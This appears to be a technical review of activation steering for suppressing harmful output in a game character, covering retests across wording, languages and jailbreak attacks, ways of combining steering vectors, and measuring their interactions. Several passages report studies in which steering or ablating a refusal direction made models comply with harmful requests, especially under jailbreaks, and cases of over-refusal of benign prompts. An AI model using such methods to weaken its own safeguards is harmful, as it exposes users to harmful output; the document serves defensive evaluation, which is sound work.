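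These papers mainly compare steering with other ways of changing the model's behaviour, not with a classifier that checks each answer for one category of harm. A developer should test against such a classifier, because a gate already contains one. If the steering vector only makes the model refuse, the developer could drop it and return a fixed refusal whenever the gate fires. This would affect the same prompts, with no risk of incoherent text. A filter on the output could also catch the racist rant about a robbery, which a gate on the prompt would miss.

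Gated steering is more useful when it produces a better response than a refusal, such as a game character who stays in role but leaves out the slur. To measure this, the developer can use the same classifier to trigger steering in one test and a fixed refusal in another, then compare how many of the affected prompts get a safe answer that a player could use.

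## Testing again with different kinds of prompt

Developers often take the prompts for building a vector, training its gate and running the test from the same source, so the three sets resemble one another even if no prompt appears twice. If GPT-4 wrote them all, for example, they may all be short, tidy English questions on a single subject. A test on such prompts can show that an intervention is selective on prompts of that kind, but players will also use slang, switch languages, mix subjects and try to get round the safeguards.

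### Selective on plain requests but not under attack

Goyal and Daumé studied this problem with steering that aims to reduce over-refusal without weakening the refusal of harmful requests.

They compared five methods on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first was difference in means. The second was a linear probe, which uses the weights of a classifier that separates the wanted examples from the unwanted ones. The third was a supervised vector, which is trained to make the wanted answers more likely. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines the linear probe and the supervised vector. The fifth was partial orthogonalisation, which Sheng and colleagues tested under the name Surgical.

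The wanted examples were benign requests with helpful answers, and the unwanted ones were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with refusals. In a second version of the first four methods, the wanted examples also included harmful requests with refusals, to protect the model's refusal of these. Partial orthogonalisation has this protection built in.

For the attack test, Goyal and Daumé combined 25 published jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts. The safety score is 1 minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, so higher is safer. These are the results for difference in means with the protective examples:

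| Model | Compliance with lookalikes | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered safety by 0.04 on plain requests and by 0.28 under attack. Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, although the smallest fall, 0.05, was not statistically significant.

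The paper's text gives these falls as percentages of the unsteered score, which makes them look larger than the absolute changes. For Llama-3.1-8B it gives a drop of 35 to 55%, or 0.19 to 0.30 from an unsteered score of 0.55. The fall of 0.28 is 51% of that score but 28 points in absolute terms, and an equivalence margin set in points must be compared with the 28.

The paper also says that steering largely preserved safety on plain requests. The main evidence is that most of the changes were not significant, which is weaker than showing equivalence. With a 3-point equivalence margin, difference in means would fail in both Llama models even without the attacks.

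The protective examples made little difference to most methods. Difference in means lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under attack by 0.28 with or without them. With the examples, the supervised vector lowered safety by 0.19 instead of 0.32, but it also became worse at reducing over-refusal. On the harder of two sets of lookalike prompts, it raised compliance by 0.32 without the examples and lowered it by 0.21 with them. The smaller drop in safety may therefore come from weaker steering rather than better selectivity.

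Prompts that aren't attacks can also expose this kind of failure. Goyal and Daumé's other experiment steered models to rely on a supplied document over memory. Steering with difference in means barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when no document was supplied, from 0.49 to 0.48, but accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.25 when the document covered a related but irrelevant subject. One such document named the 1996 basketball champions when the question was about 1994.

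### Why the attacks could have a larger effect

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness value and refuses any request above 3. A plain harmful request has a value of 6, and the same request with a jailbreak has a value of 3.5, so the model refuses both. If steering lowers every value by 1, to 5 and 2.5, the model answers the request with the jailbreak. The plain request also moved closer to the threshold, but a test that counts refusals would not show this because the model still refuses it.

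To support this explanation, they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. The disguised requests lay close to the harmless ones in all four models. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation, and they did not test whether the requests closest to the harmless group were the ones that steering caused the model to answer. The experiment therefore shows only that the overlap is a plausible cause.

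The scores give some further support for the threshold explanation in the Llama models. If we read the safety score as the share of safe answers, steering divided Llama-3.1-8B's odds of a safe answer by 2.4 on plain requests and by 3.3 under attack. These effects are much closer in size than the drops in the score itself, which were 0.04 and 0.28. In Gemma-2-2B, though, safety rose slightly on plain requests and fell under attack, so a uniform shift towards the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

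The game studio wants to suppress harmful output, but these vectors made models more compliant. The same reasoning suggests that a vector pushing towards refusal would mostly affect benign requests near the threshold, such as one for a thief's advice about locks.

### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

A vector can weaken safety even if nobody designed it to affect refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, either plain or combined with one of two simple attack templates.

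On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Under attack, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Larger models were not always more sensitive. Among the Qwen models, the average change grew steadily with model size under one template, but under the other it was larger in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 32-billion-parameter one.

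The effects were hard to predict from the names of the traits. Steering towards self-awareness made models easier to attack, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack but also more likely to refuse benign requests. A developer might subtract the second vector to reduce hostility towards gay people. The trend across steering strengths suggests that this could make the model more likely to comply with other kinds of harmful request.

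Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap with the refusal direction. Although cosine similarity is generally a poor predictor of side effects, similarity to this one direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, and almost none in the smallest model. These figures come from the attack template that showed the clearest effect and, judging from the reported statistics, from only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues, whose prompts were mostly not attacks, found no such strong link between similarity to the refusal direction and refusal.

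To test whether the overlap caused the changes, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in harmful answers by only about 15 to 25%. Under one attack on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The refusal component therefore causes only part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Vectors similar to the refusal direction may also share some other property that causes most of the change.

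### What to test again

These results suggest six retests. The failures in the table are invented examples for the game character.

| What changes | What failure would look like |
|---|---|
| Wording | Fraud answers stay the same for neatly written questions but change when players use slang. |
| Language | Every off-target category stays within its margin in English, but several do not in Spanish. |
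| Length of conversation | The character discusses a robbery in the first reply but refuses by the twentieth. |
| System prompt | The vector is selective for the thief but not when the studio reuses it for a police officer. |
| Adversarial wording | The model refuses plain weapons requests as before but answers more disguised ones. |
| Model version | After an update, the same vector at the same strength suppresses fraud as well as hate speech. |

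Each retest needs its own unsteered baseline, because the new prompts can change the model's behaviour without steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks alone lowered safety from 0.97 to 0.55, and only the further fall to 0.27 was a side effect of steering. Attacks can also reduce the floor effect, since they make the model produce more harmful answers that steering could change.

#### Wording and system prompts

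In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a steering strength once and kept it for every retest, as a developer would in a finished product. In one test, they used contrastive activation addition to reduce hallucination in a Llama-2-7B chat model. Steering raised the score for choosing the right answer from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.72 when they changed the prompt template and to 0.67 when they added a role prompt, which is similar to a new system prompt.

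The other three models in this comparison changed by at most 0.05. The published accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per test, so some of these differences may be noise. The retests show that efficacy can depend on the wording of the prompt, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also notes that it can vary between prompt templates and datasets. But the retests measured only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether off-target categories change too.

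#### Other languages

A vector can work about as well in a new language but have worse side effects there, which a test of efficacy alone would miss. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, a difference-in-means vector introduced its concept about equally well in English and in the other languages, with gains of 0.314 and 0.309 on a scale from 0 to 2. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Eleven of the 13 methods compared reduced relevance more outside English.

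Steering to make a model refuse may also work less well in some languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that ablating a refusal direction built from English prompts made models more compliant in every language tested in which they normally refuse harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested languages with less training data. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. Compliance fell from about 90% to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

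Ivanova also found that harmful and harmless prompts were much harder to tell apart by their activations in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. A gate that uses those activations would probably make more mistakes, both missing hate speech and steering harmless conversations.

#### Long conversations and new model versions

None of these studies tested selectivity over a long conversation. Side effects could build up, because each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next one. A developer could ask the same off-target questions at the start of a conversation and after 20 harmless exchanges, with and without steering. Each conversation should count as one result.

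There is little direct evidence about new model versions either. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) took a safety vector from one model and applied it to another. Safety improved and general abilities stayed broadly stable, but the effect varied in strength between models. Two different models are only a rough substitute for two versions of the same one, and the tests did not check whether the vector kept harm categories separate. An update can change the activations and how later layers use them, so the developer should repeat the full test even if the old vector still suppresses hate speech.

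The original test and five retests on one model need about 26,000 prompts, assuming ten off-target categories and the earlier figure of 433 prompts per category. Each prompt is run with and without steering. A new model version requires another round. A studio with a smaller budget could start with the languages and system prompts it uses, plus a set of attacks.

### Does training on attacks solve the problem?

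A developer could include known attacks when building the vector or choosing its strength. This may help against those attacks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not help against new ones. People who want to get round a safeguard will look for wording its developer did not anticipate.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains the steering to respond to simulations of the activations that a successful attack might produce, instead of relying on a list of known attacks. The method performed well against six families of attack and caused fewer needless refusals than two more aggressive defences. It also kept some protection when an attacker optimised the wording against the steered model. These results are better evidence than a test on the attacks used in training, but the simulations may still miss future attacks. The reported checks for side effects cover benign requests and general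 abilities, but not whether defending against one harm changes how the model handles another.

Training against attacks could cause a problem for the game studio, because some jailbreaks use role-play, as do the studio's ordinary prompts. An intervention that learns to treat role-play as a warning sign might make the model refuse to play the thief. The training data should therefore include ordinary role-play as examples to leave alone, and the test should include role-play prompts that were not in the training data, to check that the model still plays its characters.

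The developer should also keep whole families of attack out of training and report the results for each family separately, since an average could hide a family that still succeeds.

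## Why interventions interfere when they are combined

Suppose the game studio has one vector that suppresses hate speech and another that suppresses instructions for making weapons, and each is selective when used alone. Using both together can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of one of them, or make the text incoherent. The studies below tested combinations on open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters and in one case up to 70 billion. Most combined writing styles or personality traits, so they are better evidence of how interference arises than of how large it would be for two harm categories.

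### Overlapping directions

The simplest way to combine two interventions is to add both vectors to the activation:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Suppose the vectors v₁ and v₂ both have length 1 and are added with strength 1, and let c be their cosine similarity. Adding v₁ moves the activation by 1 along v₁, and adding v₂ moves it by c along v₁, so the total movement along v₁ is 1 + c. The total movement along v₂ is also 1 + c.

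| Cosine similarity | Push along each vector | Total distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the studio tuned each vector separately, combining two vectors with a similarity of 0.5 gives both behaviours 50% more steering than intended, and combining two with a similarity of −0.5 gives them half the intended amount.

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The casual and empathetic vectors had a similarity of 0.46, and the concise and expert vectors had one of −0.45. The same pair can also be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

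A common correction is to make the vectors orthogonal (perpendicular) by subtracting from v₂ its component along v₁. The push along v₁ is then exactly 1, but the push along the original v₂ is 1 + c − c², because v₁ still has a component in that direction and the subtraction has shortened v₂. With c = 0.5, the correction reduces the push along v₂ from 1.5 to 1.25, which is closer to the target of 1. With c = −0.5, it reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.25, which is further from the target. The order of subtraction also matters, because only the direction of the unchanged vector gets the intended push.

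Dividing both strengths by 1 + c makes both pushes exactly 1, but it moves the activation further when the vectors oppose each other. With c = −0.5, both strengths double, and so does the total distance the activation moves.

### Unequal lengths

Vectors built by subtracting averages differ in length, and the longer one dominates the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues compared vectors for five traits, including deception, humour and empathy, and found that the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7. The ratio was smaller deeper in the model, at 1.4 in layer 14 and 1.6 in layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth.

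Suppose, for example, that two vectors have lengths 2.8 and 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.45. Adding both moves the activation by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter vector, which slightly reverses the weaker intervention.

Scaling the vectors to equal length prevents this, but some behaviours need more steering than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined vectors for writing styles such as sarcasm or rhyme. With vectors of equal length at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the first style in each pair averaged 63.0 out of 100 and the second 49.7. The imbalance seemed smaller when each vector kept its own tuned strength.

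### Too much movement, and effects that are not proportional

Perpendicular vectors together move the activation further than any one of them does, even though they don't cancel or reinforce one another. If n vectors each have length 1, their sum has length √n, so four move the activation twice as far as one.

Damage to the text can then appear suddenly. Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at a range of multipliers, and a judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the traits and how coherent they were:

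| Multiplier | Trait score (0–10) | Coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 |

Raising the multiplier from 0 to 0.5 lowered coherence by less than 3 points, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered coherence by 44 points. Two interventions that each look harmless could therefore sharply reduce a model's coherence when combined. On average, no multiplier in this test produced a useful amount of the traits.

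Off-target effects can have thresholds too. Suppose the thief in the game refuses any request whose refusal value exceeds 3, and a question about picking locks has a value of 1.5. The hate speech vector and the weapons vector each add 1. With either vector alone, the value is 2.5 and the thief answers, but with both it is 3.5 and he refuses. Each intervention would pass a test for over-refusal on its own.

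### Gates that read altered activations

A gate can open or stay closed incorrectly if another intervention has already changed the activations it reads. Suppose the weapons gate opens when its reading at layer 20 exceeds 3, and a weapons request normally gives 3.5. If the hate speech vector, added at layer 14, lowers the reading by 1, the gate stays closed and the weapons intervention doesn't run. A vector that raised the reading could instead open the gate during a conversation about locks.

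The developer can avoid most of this by placing every gate before the first layer that any intervention changes. Activations before that layer depend only on the text so far. Steering can still affect a gate that checks each token, because it changes the text the model writes and the gate then reads, but it can't affect a gate that checks only the user's first prompt.

### Why perpendicular vectors can still interfere

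Orthogonalising the vectors removes their overlap at the layer where the developer adds them, but later layers can still combine their effects. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are the two numbers in the activation. If the activation starts at (0, 0), adding either vector alone leaves the neuron at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

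Later layers may also detect a behaviour along a different direction from the one that steers it. If they detect the second behaviour along (0.6, 0.8), adding v₁ raises that behaviour's reading by 0.6 even though v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular.

Some behaviours also conflict in the text itself. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) mentions the request to write German in title case, which clashes with the German rule of capitalising every noun. Changing the angle between two vectors can't resolve this kind of conflict.

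The experiments suggest that overlap explains only part of the interference. After Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised pairs of style vectors, the pairs still lost 28.5 points of expression in Qwen2.5-7B and 15.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the earlier attack tests, trait vectors kept most of their effect on safety in the larger models even after researchers removed the refusal component.

### Does simple addition work?

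Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree. In July, Subbiah and colleagues reported that every method they tried for combining two vectors weakened the traits. In September, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues reported in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that adding vectors can work if each is applied at the right layer and strength.

Subbiah and colleagues first tuned each vector alone, choosing layer 16 or 20 and the strength that expressed the trait best while keeping coherence at 75 or above. They then combined pairs of vectors in several ways and compared each trait's score with its score when its vector was used alone. All scores range from 0 to 100.

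| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: loss | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: loss | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalise, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

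The paper describes the drop as at least 15%. The losses in the table are about 22 to 52% of the single-vector scores. The top three methods are identical for any pair of vectors that work best at different layers.

Some of the loss in trait expression comes from weaker steering rather than interference. When a method averages n vectors, each contributes only 1/n of its length. At a fixed overall strength, each of four vectors contributes half as much as it would in a pair. This probably explains why coherence rose and the traits faded as more equal-length vectors went into the average. With four traits at once on realistic writing tasks, most methods either didn't express the traits or produced the opposite of the intended style.

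Kang and colleagues combined vectors for three other behaviours: answering in another language, answering briefly, and complying with harmful requests. They scaled every vector to length 1, then chose its layer and strength by testing it alone. The language vector worked best in the early layers of the model, and the other two worked best nearer the middle.

| | Subbiah and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
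|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Writing styles | Language, brevity, compliance with harmful requests |
| Models | Two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters | Four, with 8 to 70 billion parameters |
| Gap between layers | At most four layers | 8 to 20 layers between language and the other two |
| Comparison | The same vector used alone | A prompt asking for all the behaviours |
| Main measure | Judge's score for each trait | Harmonic mean of success on each behaviour and relevance |

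Both results can be true because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose a vector scores 80 alone and 60 in a pair, while prompting for both behaviours scores 50. The July study would report a loss of 20 points, and the September study would report that steering beat prompting by 10.

Prompting was also a weak baseline in the September study's best result. Adding the language and compliance vectors beat prompting on average in all four models, but chat models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to. The answers in that test were at most 64 tokens long, so the test could also miss a refusal that came later. The study's least favourable result came from combining language and brevity, the pair most like two writing styles. The prompts in that test were harmless and gave the models little to refuse, and addition generally did worse than prompting.

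Kang and colleagues suggest that the compliance vector combined better because it was closer to perpendicular to the language vectors. But the brevity and language vectors were nearly perpendicular too. They overlapped slightly in late layers, which doesn't explain much because the vectors were added in earlier layers. Combining all three vectors also beat prompting in every model, which suggests that the difficulty of the prompting task mattered at least as much as the angles.

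### Putting vectors at different layers

One of the older ways to reduce interference is to add each vector at a different layer. In a 2024 study described in *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues merged several vectors into one in eight ways, such as by adding or averaging them, and applied the result at a single layer. Every merged vector steered less reliably than the individual vectors, and some suppressed particular behaviours or made the model's output degenerate. Adding each vector at its own layer worked better.

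The advantage of using separate layers over averaging was less consistent when Wicaksana and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They steered four traits together, including power-seeking, and then three others, including sycophancy. For each trait, they measured how much a judge's score rose as steering grew stronger. Using separate layers beat averaging in 11 of the 14 combinations of trait and vector type in Llama, but in only 6 of 14 in Mistral. Some of the advantage in Llama may come from the dilution that averaging causes.

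Their own method, SYNC, chooses a new layer for each vector at every token. It measures how closely recent activations at each layer align with each vector, relative to the usual alignment at that layer. It then assigns each vector to the layer where its score most exceeds those of the other vectors. Because the choice uses activations from earlier tokens, a vector can't influence its own layer assignment at the same step, though steering at earlier steps may.

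SYNC scored best in 21 of the 28 cases. But it also adds the averaged vectors to the prompt at every layer, so part of the improvement may come from more steering overall rather than better placement.

### Token gates that train together

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train the vectors and their gates together. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes each token's activation as follows:

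h′ = h + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …

Each gate g is a number between 0 and 1. The method computes all the gates from the activation before any vector changes it, which avoids the gate problem within that layer. It then rescales h′ to the length of h, which limits the damage from adding several vectors at once.

Training has four goals:

- Steered activations from unwanted text should resemble those from wanted text.
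- The gates should stay nearly closed on text that is already good.
- On unwanted text, only a few gates should open (sparsity).
- The vectors should be perpendicular to one another.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these parts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 |
| Matching wanted text only | 53.8 |
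| Matching, plus closed gates on good text | 55.5 |
| Matching, plus sparsity | 56.7 |
| Matching, plus perpendicular vectors | 54.4 |
| All four goals, without rescaling | 59.9 |
| Full method | 61.9 |

Limiting which vectors acted on each token (sparsity) added 2.9 points, while making the vectors perpendicular added about half a point. The test measured only truthfulness, so their relative benefit could differ for other behaviours.

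MAT-Steer did poorly when Ghasemi and colleagues compared it with their own method. On pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average trait score only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10. In a second test, which aimed to make answers more helpful, more coherent and shorter, it made them slightly less helpful, less coherent and longer. That test used a layer that the MAT-Steer paper had selected for a different version of Llama, so better tuning might have helped.

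### Rotating the activation in a shared subspace

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, replaces addition with a rotation, which keeps the activation's length the same. Earlier work had used a rotation for one behaviour at a time. Doing several in turn reintroduces interference, because each rotation can undo part of the last and the result depends on their order. ORBIT instead makes one rotation for all the behaviours:

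1. For each behaviour, find two directions: the usual difference of means and the main remaining direction in which the paired examples differ.
2. Combine these directions into one shared subspace.
3. At each token, measure how far the activation points away from each wanted behaviour, and give more weight to the behaviours it opposes most.
4. Rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the weighted combination, and leave the rest unchanged.

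In a simple example without the extra directions, the first two numbers in an activation represent two wanted behaviours. For the activation (−3, −4, 7), the weights are 3 and 4. The part inside the subspace, (−3, −4), has length 5, and so does the combined target, (3, 4). The steered activation is therefore (3, 4, 7). Steering has reversed the signs of the numbers for both behaviours and left the third number and the overall length unchanged.

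A single shared rotation can still create interference. According to the published pseudocode, an activation of (−3, 4, 7) would become (5, 0, 7), because only the first behaviour needs correcting. This removes the second behaviour, which was already present. According to the paper's description, the method may rotate only within one behaviour's own plane in such cases, which would avoid this loss if the planes don't overlap.

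An optional step adds a small push after the rotation if a behaviour starts out weak. With this step, ORBIT raised the average score for pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B from 1.76 to 4.03, compared with 2.50 for ordinary addition. Coherence fell from 93.3 without steering to 89.0 with ORBIT and 88.0 with addition. ORBIT acted at every layer and addition at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotating.

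Ghasemi and colleagues also tested separate rotations without the shared subspace. The unsteered model scored 6.75 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. The separate rotations reached at most 7.56 for empathy and left sycophancy at about 2, while ORBIT reached 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy. This supports using a shared subspace, but the published scores are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests they are averages over only 16 prompts.

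The results were weaker for conversational tones. The paper says that all the targeted behaviours improve at every setting, but in its own figures, the score for the worst-performing tone fell by an average of 0.99 points when ORBIT steered three tones at once in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Learned steering tokens

Radevski and colleagues train a steering token for each behaviour instead of adding vectors to the model's activations. The token is a list of numbers placed after the prompt as if it were a word. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the token until it has the same effect as a written instruction such as "Answer in French". The researchers then freeze these tokens and train a composition token, which goes between the others and means roughly "and".

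They tested Qwen3-8B on combinations of requirements for language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. An answer succeeded only if it met every requirement. The table gives success rates for combinations that were not used to train the composition token.

| Method | Two behaviours (%) | Three behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
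| Steering tokens, no composition token | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with composition token | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| The same tokens plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The composition token clearly helped, especially with three behaviours, but its advantage over plain instructions depended on the model. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the tokens did slightly worse than instructions on pairs of behaviours, though combining tokens and instructions did better than either alone. Interference remained, since changing the order of three tokens in Qwen3-8B could shift the success rate by about 25 points on average.

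The near-zero scores for added vectors are poor evidence of interference. Steering vectors may be unable to enforce an exact word count even when used alone, and the judge rated the quality of their output at 1.1 out of 5. Requirements that a program can check are also very different from suppressing hate speech, where a judge has to decide what counts.

### Combining interventions on harm

Nguyen and colleagues' study comes closest of these to the studio's problem, because it steered against toxicity, social bias and untruthfulness at the same time. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.6% on the toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on the bias test. Both tests were multiple choice, so they don't measure what the model would write. The study also reports only the joint effect, without scores for the toxicity vector alone, so readers can't tell whether the bias vector strengthened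 that vector's effect, weakened it or produced part of the toxicity gain itself.

The other studies mostly strengthened unwanted traits or removed refusals, but Ghasemi and colleagues show one case of suppression, in which ORBIT made answers more casual and less expert. They leave suppressing several harmful behaviours to future work.

Earlier results on refusal suggest that combining two refusal vectors could have much the same effect as strengthening one. In Gemma-2-9B, the hate speech and crime directions had a similarity of about 0.92, and either one alone made the model refuse every benign prompt at a strength of 60. If the vectors have equal length, adding both at 30 moves the activation almost as far as adding one at 59. By adding both, the studio would nearly double the strength of a single, broad refusal intervention, and the character would probably refuse almost everything.

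Orthogonalising would prevent the doubling, but it would also shorten the crime vector by about 61%. The studio would then have the hate speech vector, which already causes refusals across categories, and the remainder of the crime vector. That remainder might contain whatever is specific to crime or have little useful effect, so the studio would have to test it as a new intervention.

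## Assigning effects to each of several interventions

If a model's answers about fraud change while several interventions are running, any one intervention or a combination could be responsible. To find out which, a developer has to run the same prompts with different interventions switched on and compare the results.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose the game studio uses one vector against hate speech and another against violence. In this invented test, it measures how many violence prompts get a harmful answer:

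| Vectors switched on | Harmful answers to violence prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Hate speech | 32 |
| Violence | 10 |
| Both | 4 |

The hate speech vector has a side effect, since on its own it cuts harmful answers about violence by 8 points. The violence vector cuts them by 30. If the two effects simply added up, both vectors together would cut them by 38 points and leave 2%, but the measured rate is 4%. The gap is the interaction:

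interaction = y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(0)

Here y(0) is the rate with neither vector on, y(A) and y(B) are the rates with only A or only B on, and y(AB) is the rate with both on. The interaction is 4 − 32 − 10 + 40 = +2 points, so the joint reduction is 2 points smaller than the sum of the separate reductions.

Researchers scale this number in different ways. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the statistician Frank Yates halved it. *PRISM* (2026), which tested pairs of instructions to a judge model, divides it by four. The studio's data would give an interaction of 2 if unscaled, 1 if halved or 0.5 if divided by four, so a report should state its formula.

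### Choosing the scale

Effects can also combine by multiplication. The hate speech vector leaves 80% of the harmful answers (32 of 40) and the violence vector leaves 25% (10 of 40). If each vector removes the same share whether or not the other is on, the two together leave 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the harmful answers, which gives a harmful-answer rate of 8%. The measured rate is 4%, so the joint effect is stronger than multiplication predicts but weaker than addition predicts.

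The conflict arises because a rate can't fall below zero. If the hate speech vector alone had removed 15 points, adding the separate effects would give a predicted joint rate of −5%. The measured joint effect would then be weaker than predicted, even if the vectors did not interfere.

The floor also matters when the predicted rate stays above zero. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper on human judgement, proves that on a bounded S-shaped scale, two effects in the same direction produce a positive interaction if all four results lie below the midpoint. If the two vectors' effects added exactly on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate of harmful answers, applying both would leave a rate of 7.3%. The formula would then give an interaction of +5.3 points solely because of the scale's shape.

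Pharmacologists have the same problem with combinations of drugs. They commonly use the multiplication rule, called Bliss independence, because adding two effects could give a total above 100%, as *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) explains. *Testing Additivity in Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurodegeneration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) describes another rule, Loewe additivity, which treats one substance as an extra dose of the other.

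Loewe additivity may suit two vectors that both work by making the model refuse. Suppose a refusal vector removes 10% of harmful answers at a strength of 1 and 80% at a strength of 2. Adding it twice at a strength of 1 is the same as adding it once at a strength of 2, which removes 80%. Multiplication predicts only 19%, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the vector interacts strongly with itself.

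The developer should choose the scale before the test, based on how the result will be used. Addition suits a claim about how many harmful answers users will see, and it matches equivalence margins set in percentage points. Multiplication is better for testing whether each vector still removes its usual share. If the vectors probably work in the same way, the fairest comparison is with one of them at a higher strength. Publishing all four rates lets readers check the alternatives.

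Some interactions appear on every scale. If the hate speech vector reduced harmful answers about violence when used alone but increased them when the violence vector was also on, no rescaling that preserved the order of the rates could make the two vectors' effects additive.

### Comparing individual prompts

Results for individual prompts can show why the two predictions disagree. The table gives one pattern, per 100 violence prompts, that fits the example, assuming that neither vector makes a safe answer harmful.

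| What stops the harmful answer | Prompts | Added to the interaction by each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The violence vector but not the hate speech vector | 24 | 0 |
| The hate speech vector but not the violence vector | 2 | 0 |
| Either vector alone | 6 | +1 |
| Only both together | 4 | −1 |
| Not even both together | 4 | 0 |

Addition counts the six prompts in the third row twice, so it predicts too large a reduction. Multiplication accounts for those six but not for the four prompts that need both vectors, so it predicts too small a reduction. The interaction is the six prompts counted twice minus the four that need both vectors, or 6 − 4 = +2.

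The same four rates could also arise if either vector alone worked on two prompts and no prompt needed both. The developer can tell these patterns apart only by comparing the answers prompt by prompt, ideally with several answers to each.

With 433 prompts and the pattern in the table, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −1 to +5 points, so these data are not enough to tell even whether the true interaction was positive.

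### Why credit depends on order

Suppose the studio wants to know how much of the total 36-point reduction came from each vector. Adding the hate speech vector first lowers the rate by 8 points, from 40% to 32%. Adding it after the violence vector lowers the rate by 6 points, from 10% to 4%.

| Vector | Points removed if added first | Points removed if added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8 | 6 | 7 |
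| Violence | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Total | 38 | 34 | 36 |

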